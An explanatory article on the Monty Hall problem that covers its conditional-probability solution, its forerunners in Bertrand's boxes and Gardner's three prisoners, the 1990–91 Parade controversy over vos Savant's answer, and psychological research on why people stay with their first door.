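# The 1990 Monty Hall controversy and its settlement by simulation

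## What is the Monty Hall problem, and why does switching win?

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle about a contestant on a television game show. The contestant chooses one of three closed doors, hoping for a car. The host opens one of the other two, revealing a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining closed door. Under the intended rules, switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. Most people who meet the puzzle think switching makes no difference, since two doors remain and only one has the car.

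The problem is named after Monty Hall, the host of *Let's Make a Deal*. *All of Monty* (Zayana and Boyer, 2023) dates the show's run on NBC and then ABC to 1963–1977. The show never staged the game in the problem. The puzzle became famous in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist known for a record IQ score, answered it in the Sunday magazine *Parade*. Thousands of readers wrote in, most of them to tell her she was wrong.

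### The question and the rules

Craig F. Whitaker of Columbia, Maryland, sent in the question. In the version that vos Savant printed, one door has a car behind it and the other two have goats. The reader picks a door, say No. 1. The host, who knows what is behind each door, then opens No. 3 to reveal a goat and offers the reader the chance to switch to No. 2. The printed version ends with the question "Is it to your advantage to switch your choice?"

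There are two strategies. Switching means taking the other closed door after the host has opened one, and staying means keeping the first choice. Vos Savant's answer was to switch, because the first door wins with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. That answer is correct under what are now the standard rules:

1. The car is equally likely to be behind any of the three doors.
2. The host always opens a door that the contestant did not choose, and always one with a goat behind it.
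3. If both of the unchosen doors have goats, the host picks between them at random.
4. The host always offers the switch.

The printed question includes few of these rules. It describes a single game in which the host knows where the car is and opens No. 3, but it gives no general policy for the host. The answer added that the host "will always avoid the one with the prize". In a later column, reprinted by d'Pug in *The Monty Hall Problem*, vos Savant wrote that the most significant condition is that the host always opens a losing door on purpose. Statisticians later argued about whether readers could have been expected to infer the remaining rules. The proofs below assume all four.

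### Counting the positions of the car

Suppose the contestant picks door No. 1. (The argument is the same for the other two doors.) By the first rule, the car is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors.

| Car behind | Host opens | Staying with No. 1 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | No. 2 or No. 3 | wins | loses |
| No. 2 | No. 3 | loses | wins |
| No. 3 | No. 2 | loses | wins |

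Staying wins in one of the three rows, and switching wins in the other two. Vos Savant printed much the same table in her second column on the puzzle, with six games, three for each strategy.

Switching wins more often than staying because it always reverses the result of the first choice. If the contestant first picks a goat, the host reveals the other goat, so switching wins the car. If the contestant first picks the car, switching gets a goat. The first pick is a goat with probability 2/3, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

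This count assumes that the host opens a goat door and offers the switch in every row. If he sometimes declined to, the rows might no longer turn up equally often among the games in which a contestant gets the offer. The third rule, on how the host chooses between two goats, does not affect the average, because switching loses in the first row whichever goat he shows.

### With door No. 3 open

The table gives the success rate of a strategy over all games. The contestant in the question is in a more particular position, having picked No. 1 and seen the host open No. 3, and might reasonably want the chances given exactly that. This calls for a conditional probability, the probability of an event given that something else is known to have happened. The formula is

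P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

where the left side reads "the probability of A given B". Let B be the event that the host opens No. 3. There are two ways for it to happen. The car may be behind No. 2, which has probability 1/3, and then the host must open No. 3. Or the car may be behind No. 1, also with probability 1/3, and then he opens No. 3 only half the time, which gives 1/6. Together these make P(B) = 1/2. The probability that the car is behind No. 2, given that No. 3 is open, is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

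If a contestant picks No. 1 in 300 games, the car is behind each door in 100 of them on average. The host opens No. 3 in all 100 games with the car behind No. 2 and in about 50 of the games with the car behind No. 1. So the host opens No. 3 in about 150 games, and switching wins 100 of them.

Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising a probability on new evidence, does the same calculation more compactly when one writes it in odds. It has three ingredients:

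- The *prior odds* are the relative chances of the three positions before the host does anything. The positions are equally likely, so for No. 1, No. 2 and No. 3 the odds are 1 : 1 : 1.
- The *likelihoods* are the chances of the evidence, here "the host opens No. 3", supposing the car to be in each position in turn. They are 1/2 if the car is behind No. 1 (he had a choice), 1 if it is behind No. 2 (he had none) and 0 if it is behind No. 3 (he never reveals the car).
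- The *posterior odds* are the relative chances after the evidence. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/2 : 1 : 0, which is the same as 1 : 2 : 0.

Dividing each number in the odds by their total, 3, gives probabilities of 1/3 for No. 1, 2/3 for No. 2 and 0 for No. 3. No. 2 is twice as probable as No. 1 entirely because of the likelihoods. The host is twice as likely to open No. 3 when the car is behind No. 2 as when it is behind No. 1.

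A person can know the formula and still get this wrong by conditioning on the wrong event. Scientific American's *Let's make a deal* reproduces a calculation by a reader who did so. With the doors renumbered to match the game above, the reader took B to be the event that the car is not behind No. 3. That event has probability 2/3. The car is behind No. 1 with probability 1/3, and whenever it is, B is true as well, so the formula gives (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The arithmetic is fine. But the contestant has learned more than that the car is not behind No. 3. The contestant has learned that a host who was bound to avoid the car opened No. 3, which is a different event with a different probability. (The reader's figure would be right for an ignorant host, one who opened a door without knowing where the car was and happened to show a goat.)

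Scientific American repairs this by taking B as the event that the host shows a goat behind one of the unchosen doors. This is certain to happen, so P(B) = 1 and No. 1 keeps its 1/3. Conditioning on the particular door he opens also gives 1/3, but that result depends on the third rule. If the car is behind No. 1, the host opens No. 3 half the time. If the car is not behind No. 1, it is equally likely to be behind No. 2 or No. 3, so he again opens No. 3 half the time. His opening No. 3 is therefore no evidence about whether the car is behind No. 1.

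Vos Savant made the point with a shell game. She puts a pea under one of three shells, the reader puts a finger on one, and she lifts an empty shell from the other two. She can and will do this wherever the finger is, she wrote, so "we've learned nothing to allow us to revise the odds" on the chosen shell. That is true if she picks at random whenever both other shells are empty. But if she tended to lift the right-hand one, her choice would give the reader information about the odds on the chosen shell.

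### A million doors

In her first answer, vos Savant illustrated the advantage of switching with a game of a million doors. The contestant picks No. 1, and the host, who always avoids the prize, opens all the others except No. 777,777. "You'd switch to that door pretty fast, wouldn't you?" she wrote.

Suppose there are a million doors, the player picks No. 1, and the host opens every other door except No. 777,777. Hardly anyone feels that the two remaining doors are equally good, because the first choice was almost certainly wrong and the host clearly had a reason for leaving No. 777,777 closed. With three doors, the first choice is still probably wrong and the host's choice is still informative, but both facts are harder to notice when the first choice fails only two times in three and the host leaves one of just two doors closed. If the car is behind No. 777,777, the host is certain to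 leave that door closed. If it is behind No. 1, the host can leave any of the other 999,999 doors closed, and a random choice would be No. 777,777 with probability 1/999,999. By Bayes' rule, the odds are therefore 999,999 to 1 in favour of switching.

The host opens one door in the original game and 999,998 in this one, but a formula that a correspondent named D. L. Ferguson sent to the statistician Steve Selvin covers both. If there are n doors and the host opens p of them, all losers, a contestant who switches to one of the remaining doors wins with probability (n − 1) / [n(n − p − 1)]. Three doors with one opened gives 2/3, and a million doors with 999,998 opened gives 999,999 in a million. With four doors and one opened, switching wins 3/8 of the time against 1/4 for staying. With a million doors and only one opened, the gain is too small to notice. Switching is better in every version,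 but the size of the advantage depends on how many doors the host opens, and the million-door example is persuasive because he opens nearly all of them.

### Bertrand, Gardner and Selvin

This mathematics was not new in 1990. Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* gives an English version of a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Three boxes look alike, and each has two drawers with a coin in each. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each kind. Someone picks a box at random, so the chance that it is the mixed one is 1/3. The person then opens one drawer. Whether the coin is gold or silver, only two boxes remain possible, and one is the mixed box, so the chance seems to have risen to 1/2.

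Bertrand thought it absurd that opening a drawer could change the chance of having the mixed box, and he located the mistake in treating the two remaining boxes as equally likely. He asked the reader to imagine three hundred boxes, a hundred of each kind, with one drawer open in each. All hundred double-gold boxes would show gold, and on average so would fifty of the mixed ones. About 50 of the 150 visible gold coins would therefore be in mixed boxes, so the chance of having the mixed box is still 1/3. The likelihoods are the same in the game show, where a host with the car behind No. 1 opens No. 3 half the time, just as a mixed box shows gold half the time.

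The online notebook *Bertrand's Boxes* objects to Bertrand's reasoning on the grounds that opening a drawer can change the probability. If each box has three drawers and the mixed box holds two gold coins and one silver, finding a gold coin raises the chance of having the mixed box from 1/3 to 2/5. The objection is correct, but Bertrand's original boxes have a symmetry that this variant lacks. Gold and silver are interchangeable in them, so the chance of having the mixed box must be the same after seeing gold as after seeing silver. The two chances must average 1/3, so each is 1/3. The host's random pick between two goats provides the same symmetry in the Monty Hall problem.

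Seventy years later, Gardner (1959) told a story in *Mathematical Games*, his Scientific American column, about three condemned prisoners, A, B and C. The governor has pardoned one of them, chosen by lot, and the warden knows which. Prisoner A asks the warden to name one of the other two who will die, and to flip a coin between them if A is the one pardoned. The warden names B. A concludes that the pardon is now between himself and C, and that his chances have risen to 1/2.

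They have not. A's chance is still 1/3, and C's is 2/3. Gardner proved it by listing four cases with their probabilities:

- C has the pardon and the warden names B (1/3).
- B has the pardon and the warden names C (1/3).
- A has the pardon and the warden names B (1/6).
- A has the pardon and the warden names C (1/6).

Once the warden has named B, only the first and third cases remain, and the first is twice as likely as the third. Someone who gives each of the four cases a probability of 1/4 will get 1/2. Gardner also anticipated the million-door example with a pack of cards in which the ace of spades means death. A draws one card, and someone who can see the rest turns up fifty that are not the ace. Two cards remain face down, but A's chance of having escaped the ace is still 51/52.

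The three prisoners problem became a standard puzzle. Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem* lists versions by Frederick Mosteller in 1965 and by the biologist John Maynard Smith in 1968. The puzzle provoked arguments well before *Parade* did. Falk (1992) notes that Gardner and Mosteller both reported getting more letters about it than about anything else.

Selvin, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the game show in the first of two letters he wrote to The American Statistician in 1975. The letter, which Zayana and Boyer reprint without its solution, is a comic dialogue with a host named "Monte Hall". One of three boxes holds the keys to a new Lincoln Continental. The contestant takes box B and refuses several cash offers for it. The host then opens box A, which is empty, says that box B now has a 1/2 probability of holding the keys, and offers $1,000 for it. The contestant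 instead asks to trade box B for box C, which the host calls weird.

Several readers wrote in to say Selvin's answer was wrong. His second letter, *On the Monty Hall Problem* (Selvin, 1975), gave the puzzle its name and stated the assumptions behind his solution. The host knows which box has the keys, and he chooses at random when he can open either of two boxes without exposing them. Selvin then calculated the conditional probability that the keys were in each box, which was 1/3 for the contestant's own box and 2/3 for the other unopened box.

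He also quoted a letter from the real Monty Hall, who objected that contestants on his show could not exchange boxes once one had been opened. Hall wrote that he was no student of statistics, but he correctly said that the contestant's chance is still one in three after the host opens an empty box, even though it seems better. Chance's *Monty Hall and the 'Leibniz Illusion'* describes the readership of *The American Statistician* as a select group of specialists, whereas millions of people read *Parade*. A correct solution had been in print for fifteen years when *Parade* readers saw the question.

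## What happened after the answer appeared in Parade?

The argument over vos Savant's answer lasted most of a year. It took up three more of her columns and reached the front page of the New York Times. Gunderson's *A Hall of shame?* dates the first answer to 9 September 1990 and the next two columns to 2 December 1990 and 17 February 1991. The fourth column appeared on 7 July 1991, two weeks before the Times story.

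### The first answer

Vos Savant's first answer was six sentences long. She gave the two probabilities and described a version of the game with a million doors. She did not list the possible positions of the car or calculate anything, so readers unconvinced by the million-door version had no other argument to check.

Michael Grice of Madison, Wisconsin, disagreed with vos Savant and sent the question to The Straight Dope, a newspaper column that answers readers' factual questions. Its writer, Cecil Adams (1990), told him on 2 November in *On "Let's Make a Deal," you pick Door #1* that he was right and vos Savant was wrong. Adams wrote that with one door out of contention, the other two each have one chance in two of hiding the prize, and he called vos Savant's example with a million doors "a bit of pretzel logic".

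A Chicago reader, Robert E. Johanson, then corrected Adams with a shorter argument than any in Parade. A contestant who has resolved never to switch might as well not have the option, and without the option the chance of winning is plainly 1/3. Switching must therefore win the other 2/3. Adams conceded. He admitted that he had not been paying much attention and had assumed that vos Savant was being careless again. (He also questioned whether the host would always open a door, an objection that hardly any of her printed critics raised.)

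Several of Cecil Adams's readers then wrote to say that he had been right the first time. John Ratnaswamy of Chicago imagined a player who draws one card from a full pack, hoping for the ace of spades, while the dealer turns up other cards, none of them the ace. After one wrong card, he argued, the player has 1 chance in 51 and the dealer has 50 in 51, and after fifty wrong cards each has 1 in 2. This is correct if the dealer turns up the cards without looking, like a host who doesn't know where the prize is. But the dealer in Adams's example looks first and avoids the ace. Adams told these readers to play the game and see what happened.

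### The December column

On 2 December vos Savant printed three letters, all from writers who signed as PhDs. In the first, Robert Sachs of George Mason University told her "You blew it!" and argued that showing one door to be a loser changes the probability of each remaining door to 1/2, since neither has "any reason to be more likely". He wrote that, as a professional mathematician, he was very concerned about the public's lack of mathematical skills, and asked her to help by confessing her error and being more careful in future.

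Scott Smith of the University of Florida also told her that she had blown it, and that the odds were the same whether or not the contestant switched. He wrote that the country had enough mathematical illiteracy already and "we don't need the world's highest IQ propagating more". Barry Pasternack of the California Faculty Association was gentler, telling her that the answer was wrong but that many of his academic colleagues had also struggled with the problem.

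Sachs at least gave a reason, but he overlooked the host's role. Under the standard rules, the host had to open a door without the car behind it, which made No. 2 more likely to have the car.

Vos Savant stood by her answer and this time gave a proof, using the shell game and a six-game table that readers could check by hand. She also suggested playing the game with two jokers and an ace. A few hundred rounds would be tedious, she wrote, so perhaps teachers could assign them as extra credit, "or for punishment". By her own account, which d'Pug reprints, the magazine received a flood of calls and faxes the day after this column appeared. Some made wild accusations of intellectual irresponsibility, and in the following days some of the same people sent embarrassed retractions.

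The column also set off a discussion on sci.math, a public message board for mathematics on Usenet, a network that predates the web. Regulars there already knew the puzzle, and one was glad that it had appeared in vos Savant's column instead of the group. On 4 December, Captain Trott (1990) complained in *Monty Hall Makes the Rounds* that she had answered "incompletely" and that three mathematicians had corrected her with equally incomplete answers. Other posters did not accept her answer.

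James Smith, of Newcastle University in Australia, listed the cases, which the critics in Parade had not done. Suppose the car is behind door A. If the player picks A, the host can open B or C, and the player can then stay or switch, which makes four cases. If the player picks B or C, the host can open only one door, so each pick gives two cases, for four more. The player wins in four of the eight cases, and Smith concluded that the chances were 50-50.

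Heine Rasmussen, of the Norwegian School of Economics, replied that Smith had treated the eight cases as equally probable although four of them begin with the player picking A, which happens only a third of the time. Gardner had warned against the same mistake in his prisoners problem. Smith's list also hides the advantage of switching by pooling the two strategies. Even with the right weights, the total would be 1/2, the average of the 1/3 chance of winning by staying and the 2/3 chance by switching.

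Kevin Quitt could not see why the contestant's odds should differ from those of someone who walks in late, sees two closed doors and one open one, and does not know which door the contestant chose. That person has one chance in two of guessing right. Several posters answered that a probability depends on what a person knows. Russell Turpin gave the example of a tossed coin that Joe has seen land heads but Sam has not seen, so heads has probability 1 for Joe and 1/2 for Sam. On 6 December Quitt gave in ("Gods, but I hate it when I'm wrong") and offered to explain the answer patiently to anyone who still disagreed. By then other posters had urged doubters to try the game with cards, and one had posted a computer simulation, but Quitt did not say what had persuaded him.

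### The February column

In the third column, on 17 February 1991, vos Savant printed nine more letters against her and one in her favour. The critics were angrier than in December, perhaps because she had not backed down.

- Frank Rose of the University of Michigan held up the example of Einstein, who became better loved after admitting his errors.
- James Rauff of Millikin University wrote that he had expertise in the matter.
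- Charles Reid of the University of Florida recommended a standard textbook on probability.
- W. Robert Smith of Georgia State University suggested that she keep the addresses of some high school and college students for help with future columns.
- Kent Ford of Dickinson State University was in shock that she did not see her mistake "after being corrected by at least three mathematicians".
- Everett Harman of the U.S. Army Research Institute looked on the bright side. If all those PhDs were wrong, he wrote, the country would be in very serious trouble.
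- E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown University hoped that the controversy would draw attention to a national crisis in mathematical education. He asked, "How many irate mathematicians are needed to get you to change your mind?"
- Glenn Calkins of Western State College wrote "You are the goat!"
- Don Edwards of Sunriver, Oregon, wrote "Maybe women look at math problems differently than men."

Most of these letters appeal to the authority of the writer, a textbook or the mathematicians who had already written in. Bobo, like Sachs and Scott Smith before him, saw the answer as a sign of the nation's poor mathematics. None of the nine letters, as Parade printed them, gives a reason for the even-odds answer or identifies an error in the six-game table, although the table had been in print for eleven weeks and one wrong row would have disproved it.

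Seth Kalson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supported vos Savant's answer. He reported that most of his colleagues had thought she was wrong, and that he had too at first.

Vos Savant reported that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her answer. Overall, nine readers in ten disagreed with her. She replied that "math answers aren't determined by votes". Weiner (1995) quotes this line with approval in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, then objects to her assumptions about the host.

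She also had a new way of explaining the answer. After the host has opened a door, a UFO lands on the stage and a little green woman gets out. The host asks her to point to one of the two closed doors. Vos Savant wrote that the woman has one chance in two of finding the car because she has not had the help the host gave the contestant. The same kind of latecomer had bothered Quitt in December, and he got the same explanation on sci.math. Finally, vos Savant called on mathematics classes across the country to play the game with paper cups and a penny, two hundred times for each strategy, and to send her the results.

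### How many letters, and from whom?

The usual total for the letters, 10,000, comes from Tierney's (1991) front-page Times story, *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, which gives it as vos Savant's own estimate. Later retellings state it more firmly. Gunderson, for example, gives "over 10,000". Tierney wrote that the great majority of the 10,000 disagreed with vos Savant. This is a little hard to reconcile with her July column, in which she reported both thousands of letters about the trials and majorities on her side. The figure may mix mail from before and after the trials, or it may be imprecise.

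The percentages also come from vos Savant, and they date from February, before the classes had reported. If all three describe the same set of letters, only about 7% came from universities, since that is the share at which 92% and 65% average to 90%. This estimate is rough because "nine out of ten" is a round number. Academics who wrote in were wrong less often than the other writers, and more than a third of the university letters took her side.

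These figures come only from people who chose to write, so they don't measure opinion among Parade's readers or among mathematicians. A mathematician who thought the magazine was misinforming millions of people had more reason to write than a reader who thought the answer was correct. The percentages probably overstate how many readers disagreed, though nobody can say by how much.

Tierney also reported that close to 1,000 of the critical letters were signed with a PhD. This is the source of the claim that a thousand mathematicians got the problem wrong, but a PhD can be in any subject. Tierney wrote that many of the letters were on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments, but he did not count the mathematicians separately.

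At least two people tried to find out who the printed critics were. After the Times story, Alexander (1991) started another sci.math thread, *Monty on the Front Page*. In it, Jan Willem Nienhuys, of the mathematics department at Eindhoven University of Technology, looked up the nine February critics in a world directory of mathematicians and the combined membership list of three American mathematical societies. He could not find five of them (Rose, Reid, W. Robert Smith, Ford and Harman). He found Bobo and Calkins, a James Rauff at a different college, and matches for Don Edwards only in South Carolina and Houston.

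Lo Bello (1991) did much the same in *Ask Marilyn*, published that October in the British journal The Mathematical Gazette. Lo Bello, who taught mathematics at Allegheny College in Pennsylvania, counted twelve critics in the two columns and found only five of them in the societies' membership list. He called all twelve PhDs, although Parade had printed three of the names without the title.

The checks make it doubtful that the typical PhD among the letter-writers was a professional mathematician, though a missing name is only weak evidence because mathematicians don't have to join a society. Some of the letter-writers certainly were professional mathematicians, including Sachs and Bobo, whom Tierney identified as professors of mathematics.

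Nienhuys cautioned that vos Savant had printed only a sentence or two from each letter, so it was not clear exactly what the writers had argued. Some might have made a different assumption about the host, or told her that she should have been clearer. The near-absence of calculation in the printed letters could be partly due to the editing. Vos Savant, who was not a neutral witness but was the only person to have read all the letters, told Tierney that her professorial critics "never got beyond their first mistaken impression".

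### The mathematicians become the story

By spring, the critics' mistake was more newsworthy than the puzzle. Posner (1991) told the story in *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy*, published in the summer issue of the Skeptical Inquirer, a magazine that usually examined claims of the paranormal. Innumeracy is the mathematical counterpart of illiteracy, and an editorial note pointed readers to John Paulos's 1988 book of that name. The critics had accused vos Savant of innumeracy, and Posner made the same charge against them. He quoted their remarks from both columns alongside her explanations, and predicted embarrassment for mathematics instructors who would accept her answer only after tallying the results of the trials. He did not discuss whether she had stated the host's rule clearly enough. His article drew more letters than any other in the magazine's fifteen years.

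Vos Savant published the results in her fourth column, on 7 July. Teachers and pupils wrote that switching had won about twice as often as staying, and she said the reports from people who had played by hand were nearly unanimous. Eugene Mosca, a physicist at the U.S. Naval Academy, had not needed a trial. He had posted a written solution on his department's bulletin board and declared that she was right. His colleagues gave him abuse all morning, but most of them agreed with him by late afternoon, and one overconfident professor owed him a dinner. Lawrence Bryan of San Jose wrote to ask whether she had worked out the answer herself or had help from a mathematician.

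Half of the readers whose letters vos Savant had printed earlier wrote again to say they had changed their minds. Only one, Edwards, wrote to say he had not. He told her, "There is such a thing as female logic", and she replied, "Oh hush, now."

Tierney's story appeared on 21 July. He wrote that people had argued about the answer at the Central Intelligence Agency and among fighter pilots in the Persian Gulf, and that classes at more than 1,000 schools had tested it. He quoted more critics, including Mary Jane Still of Palm Beach Junior College, whose mathematics department had enjoyed "a good, self-righteous laugh" at vos Savant's expense. He also played the game at Monty Hall's dining table, where switching did better until Hall began to choose when to offer it. Tierney concluded that vos Savant's critics were "dead wrong", but that her wording had a small flaw.

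By then Sachs had changed his mind. He told Tierney he had written vos Savant a second letter, saying that "after removing my foot from my mouth I'm now eating humble pie". Parade had printed his name and university, and strangers had been writing to berate him. He had vowed to answer them all as penance. "It's been an intense professional embarrassment," he said. Tierney did not report what had persuaded Sachs.

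According to Tierney, Sachs was one of the few who admitted his mistake. Many of the academic critics eventually agreed with vos Savant, but most did not bother to tell her. This is consistent with her own report that half of the critics whose letters were printed had recanted. Critics named in a national magazine had more to gain by writing again than the hundreds who could change their minds in private.

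Other mathematicians were sympathetic. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard professor of probability and statistics and former professional magician, told Tierney that there was no disgrace in getting this problem wrong. He had known the answer for so many years that he could not remember his first reaction to it, but his first reactions to similar problems had been wrong "time after time".

### After the front page

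The Times story set off nearly three weeks of argument on sci.math, where people disagreed about how disgraceful the professors' mistake was. One poster asked for the critics' names so that he could rule out some graduate schools. Marc Roussel of the University of Toronto objected that the problem was subtle and that failing to understand it had no bearing on someone's ability to do topology. He thought everyone should leave the professors alone unless they were statisticians. Mark Johnson answered that anyone, including a professor, could get the problem wrong, but that these critics had used their credentials to bash vos Savant.

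Eric Postpischil went further, writing that mathematics differs from other fields because it rests on proof, so a mathematician who wants to show that a statement is false should use deduction, "not calumny and authority". He accepted that a topologist might well make a mistake on a probability problem, but said the critics had claimed authority when they should have been checking the argument. He added, with Bobo in mind, that no branch of mathematics should settle its issues by counting irate mathematicians.

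When Nienhuys began looking up the letter-writers' names, Jim Propp warned against anything resembling "an intellectual witch-hunt", since they might never have expected such publicity. He also thought that people who were smug about the "vos Savant Nine" might come to resemble them. Nienhuys replied that he only wanted to know whether they were mathematicians. Patrick Fleury instead blamed the Times, which he thought had published experts' remarks without checking their credentials.

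A dispute like the one in the Parade letters soon arose in the same thread. Theodore Kaldis posted a correct table of the cases. Alton Harkcom, writing from an electronics company in Tokyo, accused him of ignorance and argued that a player who switches only trades one door's probability of 1/3 for another's. Mark Prysant pointed out that this cannot be right, because the car is certainly behind one of the two closed doors and two probabilities of 1/3 do not add up to 1. On 6 August Harkcom admitted that his solution was wrong, writing that a sample set of data had given twice as many wins for switching as for staying.

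## Why did even odds seem obvious, even to mathematicians?

The even-odds answer comes from a piece of reasoning that works in many other situations. Sachs compressed it into a sentence when he wrote that neither remaining door had any reason to be the likelier one. In full, it goes like this:

1. The car is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors, so No. 1 and No. 2 start with equal chances.
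2. The host opens No. 3 and shows a goat, so the car is not behind No. 3.
3. Learning this gives the contestant no reason to prefer No. 1 to No. 2, or No. 2 to No. 1.
4. The two doors therefore still have equal chances. One of them has the car, so each has probability 1/2.

This is more careful than counting the closed doors and dividing, because the equality in step 4 comes from the equality in step 1. If the car had been twice as likely to start behind No. 1 as behind No. 2, the same reasoning would preserve the two-to-one ratio. *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) describes people reasoning this way in an experiment by the psychologists Shimojo and Ichikawa. The experiment used a version of the three prisoners problem in which two of the prisoners had unequal initial chances of a pardon. People who relied on the even-odds argument almost always kept the original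 ratio between those chances.

The mistake is in step 3. Under the standard rules, the host cannot open the contestant's door or the door with the car. He is therefore twice as likely to open No. 3 when the car is behind No. 2 as when it is behind No. 1, so his opening No. 3 is evidence that the car is behind No. 2. He could have opened No. 2 but didn't, which makes the car more likely to be there. No. 1 would have stayed closed wherever the car was, so the contestant learns nothing from seeing it closed.

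Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, explains the mistake in terms of conditional probability. Anyone who reaches 1/2 this way assumes that the host is as likely to open No. 3 when the car is behind No. 1 as when it is behind No. 2, and so treats the host's choice of door as independent of the car's position. Alvarado, of the University of Virginia's School of Data Science, thinks people habitually treat events as independent until something proves otherwise. The contestant sees no such proof, because the dependence lies in what the host would have done in other games, and the contestant sees only one.

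### When the argument is right

Mueser, an economist, and Granberg, a sociologist, wrote a puzzle that looks almost the same as the Monty Hall problem, but the correct answer is even odds. A traveller reaches a fork with three roads, only one of which goes to Bath. An English philosopher offers to write each road's destination on a separate piece of paper. The traveller is to choose a road first and then draw one of the papers at random. The traveller chooses road 1 and draws the paper for road 3, which does not go to Bath.

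The traveller has no reason to change to road 2. The paper for road 3 was as likely to turn up if road 1 goes to Bath as if road 2 does, so step 3 of the argument is true and the conclusion follows. The same is true of a host who doesn't know where the car is. If he opens one of the two unchosen doors, he is as likely to open No. 3 and find a goat when the car is behind No. 1 as when it is behind No. 2.

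So the critics had a good rule: when one option drops out, keep the relative odds of the remaining options the same. But the rule only holds if the news was equally likely whichever remaining option is right. People can usually ignore this condition, because news that rules out an option seldom comes from someone who is avoiding their first guess. Mueser and Granberg asked students whether puzzles like this one resembled any decision in real life. About half gave an answer, and roughly a quarter of those compared the puzzles to changing an answer on a multiple-choice exam. A student who learns that option C is wrong usually learns it from a source that ignored which option the student had marked. If the first answer was a pure guess, the remaining options are still equally likely.

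### What people choose the first time

Most people who play the game once in an experiment stay with their first door, and this has held wherever researchers have tested it. Granberg and Brown reported in 1995 that 13% of 228 people switched. According to Mueser and Granberg, the switching rate was about as low when people could win money for a correct answer, and it did not depend on whether the question said that the host knew where the car was. *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Granberg, 1999) covered students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States. All four groups tended to stay when they should have switched, with no significant difference between them, so the tendency is unlikely to depend on having grown up with an American game show.

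These people might have stayed because the question did not include enough information about the host. Mueser and Granberg tested this by stating the host's rule in some versions of the question but not in others. They gave questionnaires to 328 undergraduates, who took part for extra credit in an economics course. Each student saw one of three types of question. All three began with a thoroughly honest host who has put a car behind one of three doors, and ended with the contestant pointing to No. 1 and the host showing a goat behind No. 3. The table gives the students' answers to the first question in the booklet, which did not mention the host's motives.

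| What the question told students about the host | Chance of winning by switching | Students who switched |
|---|---|---|
| He promised in advance to open another door and reveal a goat | 2/3 | 19% of 54 |
| Only that he opened No. 3 | Depends on his rule | 11% of 53 |
| He promised to open one of the three doors at random | 1/2 | 18% of 56 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. About 80% of the students said the probability of winning was 1/2 whether they stayed or switched. Among those who read that the host would reveal a goat, 8% correctly gave 1/3 for staying, and fewer than 2% gave 2/3 for switching. Most of the 19% who chose to switch therefore didn't know how much it would help them.

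With about 55 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the wording, but it rules out a large one. If the missing rules had been the main reason for the even-odds answer, supplying them should have changed the answers of far more than a fifth of the students. Instead, students responded the same way whether the host was bound to show a goat or opened a door at random.

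### Four explanations

People may give the even-odds answer because they assume the remaining options are equally likely, or because they don't consider how the host chose which door to open. The problem may also overload their working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Or they may dislike giving up a door they have chosen. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they don't all explain the same behaviour, because a contestant has to judge how likely each door is and also decide which to take. Someone who thinks the doors are equally likely has no reason to prefer either, so that belief does not explain why four out of five people stay.

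When Mueser and Granberg asked students to explain their probabilities, between 75% and 90% wrote that the car was behind one of two doors, so the odds must be equal. *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) reports an experiment that varied the number of doors and prizes. People's estimates matched the number of prizes divided by the number of unopened doors, as if what had happened earlier in the game did not matter.

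But people don't apply this rule to every problem with the same structure. Mueser and Granberg point out that nearly half of the people in Shimojo and Ichikawa's study of the three prisoners said, correctly, that the prisoner's chance of a pardon was still 1/3 after the warden had named someone else. Only 8% of their own students gave the equivalent answer for the contestant's first door. The two studies used different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, a reader of the prisoners problem is led to ask whether hearing a name from the warden could really improve the prisoner's chances, and nothing in the game-show question raises a similar doubt. People who answer 1/3 are not necessarily thinking about how the warden chooses a name, either. The same people in Shimojo and Ichikawa's study kept answering 1/3 when the problem stated that the warden favoured one name over another, which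 made 1/3 wrong.

Reluctance to give up the first door is a better explanation of why people stay. Mueser and Granberg found that a large majority of the students who thought the odds were equal stayed anyway. Up to half of the students who gave a reason for staying wrote something like "My first choice is usually right." John Petrocelli, a social psychologist at Wake Forest University, said in Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong* that people dwell on what might have been far more after switching and losing than after staying and losing, probably because it feels worse to have had the car and lost it. Monty Hall told Tierney that once he had opened a door, contestants thought their own door had an even chance and were reluctant to give it up, however much money he offered.

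Mueser and Granberg's students were more willing to switch for money. In some of the later questions, the host offered them $100 to switch, which they would keep whether or not they won the car. Among students told that he would reveal a goat and wanted them to win, 28% switched without the offer and 78% with it. When he wanted them to lose, 32% switched without the offer and 56% with it. Because the money was imaginary and the offer could also hint at where the car was, the results don't show how much money it takes to overcome attachment to the first door. They do suggest that many students stayed because they saw no reason to switch.

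Some people may also stay because they suspect the host. He knows where the car is and may not want to give it away, so a contestant is generally wise to refuse his offer. When the question left the host's rule open, 30% of students switched if he wanted them to win and 11% if he wanted them to lose. When the question stated his rule, his wishes made almost no difference, as it should be. So at least some students were thinking carefully about the host's motives. But suspicion cannot be the main reason people stayed when the rule was stated, and it doesn't lead to a probability of 1/2.

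The evidence on memory is harder to interpret. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird theorized that people solve such problems by keeping a mental model of each possibility in mind, and fail when there are too many to track. More doors should then make the problem harder. In *The Collapsing Choice Theory*, Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev (2008) predicted that more doors would make it easier. With too many options to consider separately, people would lump them into "my choice" and "all the others", and would assign the whole probability of the second group to the last door left in it.

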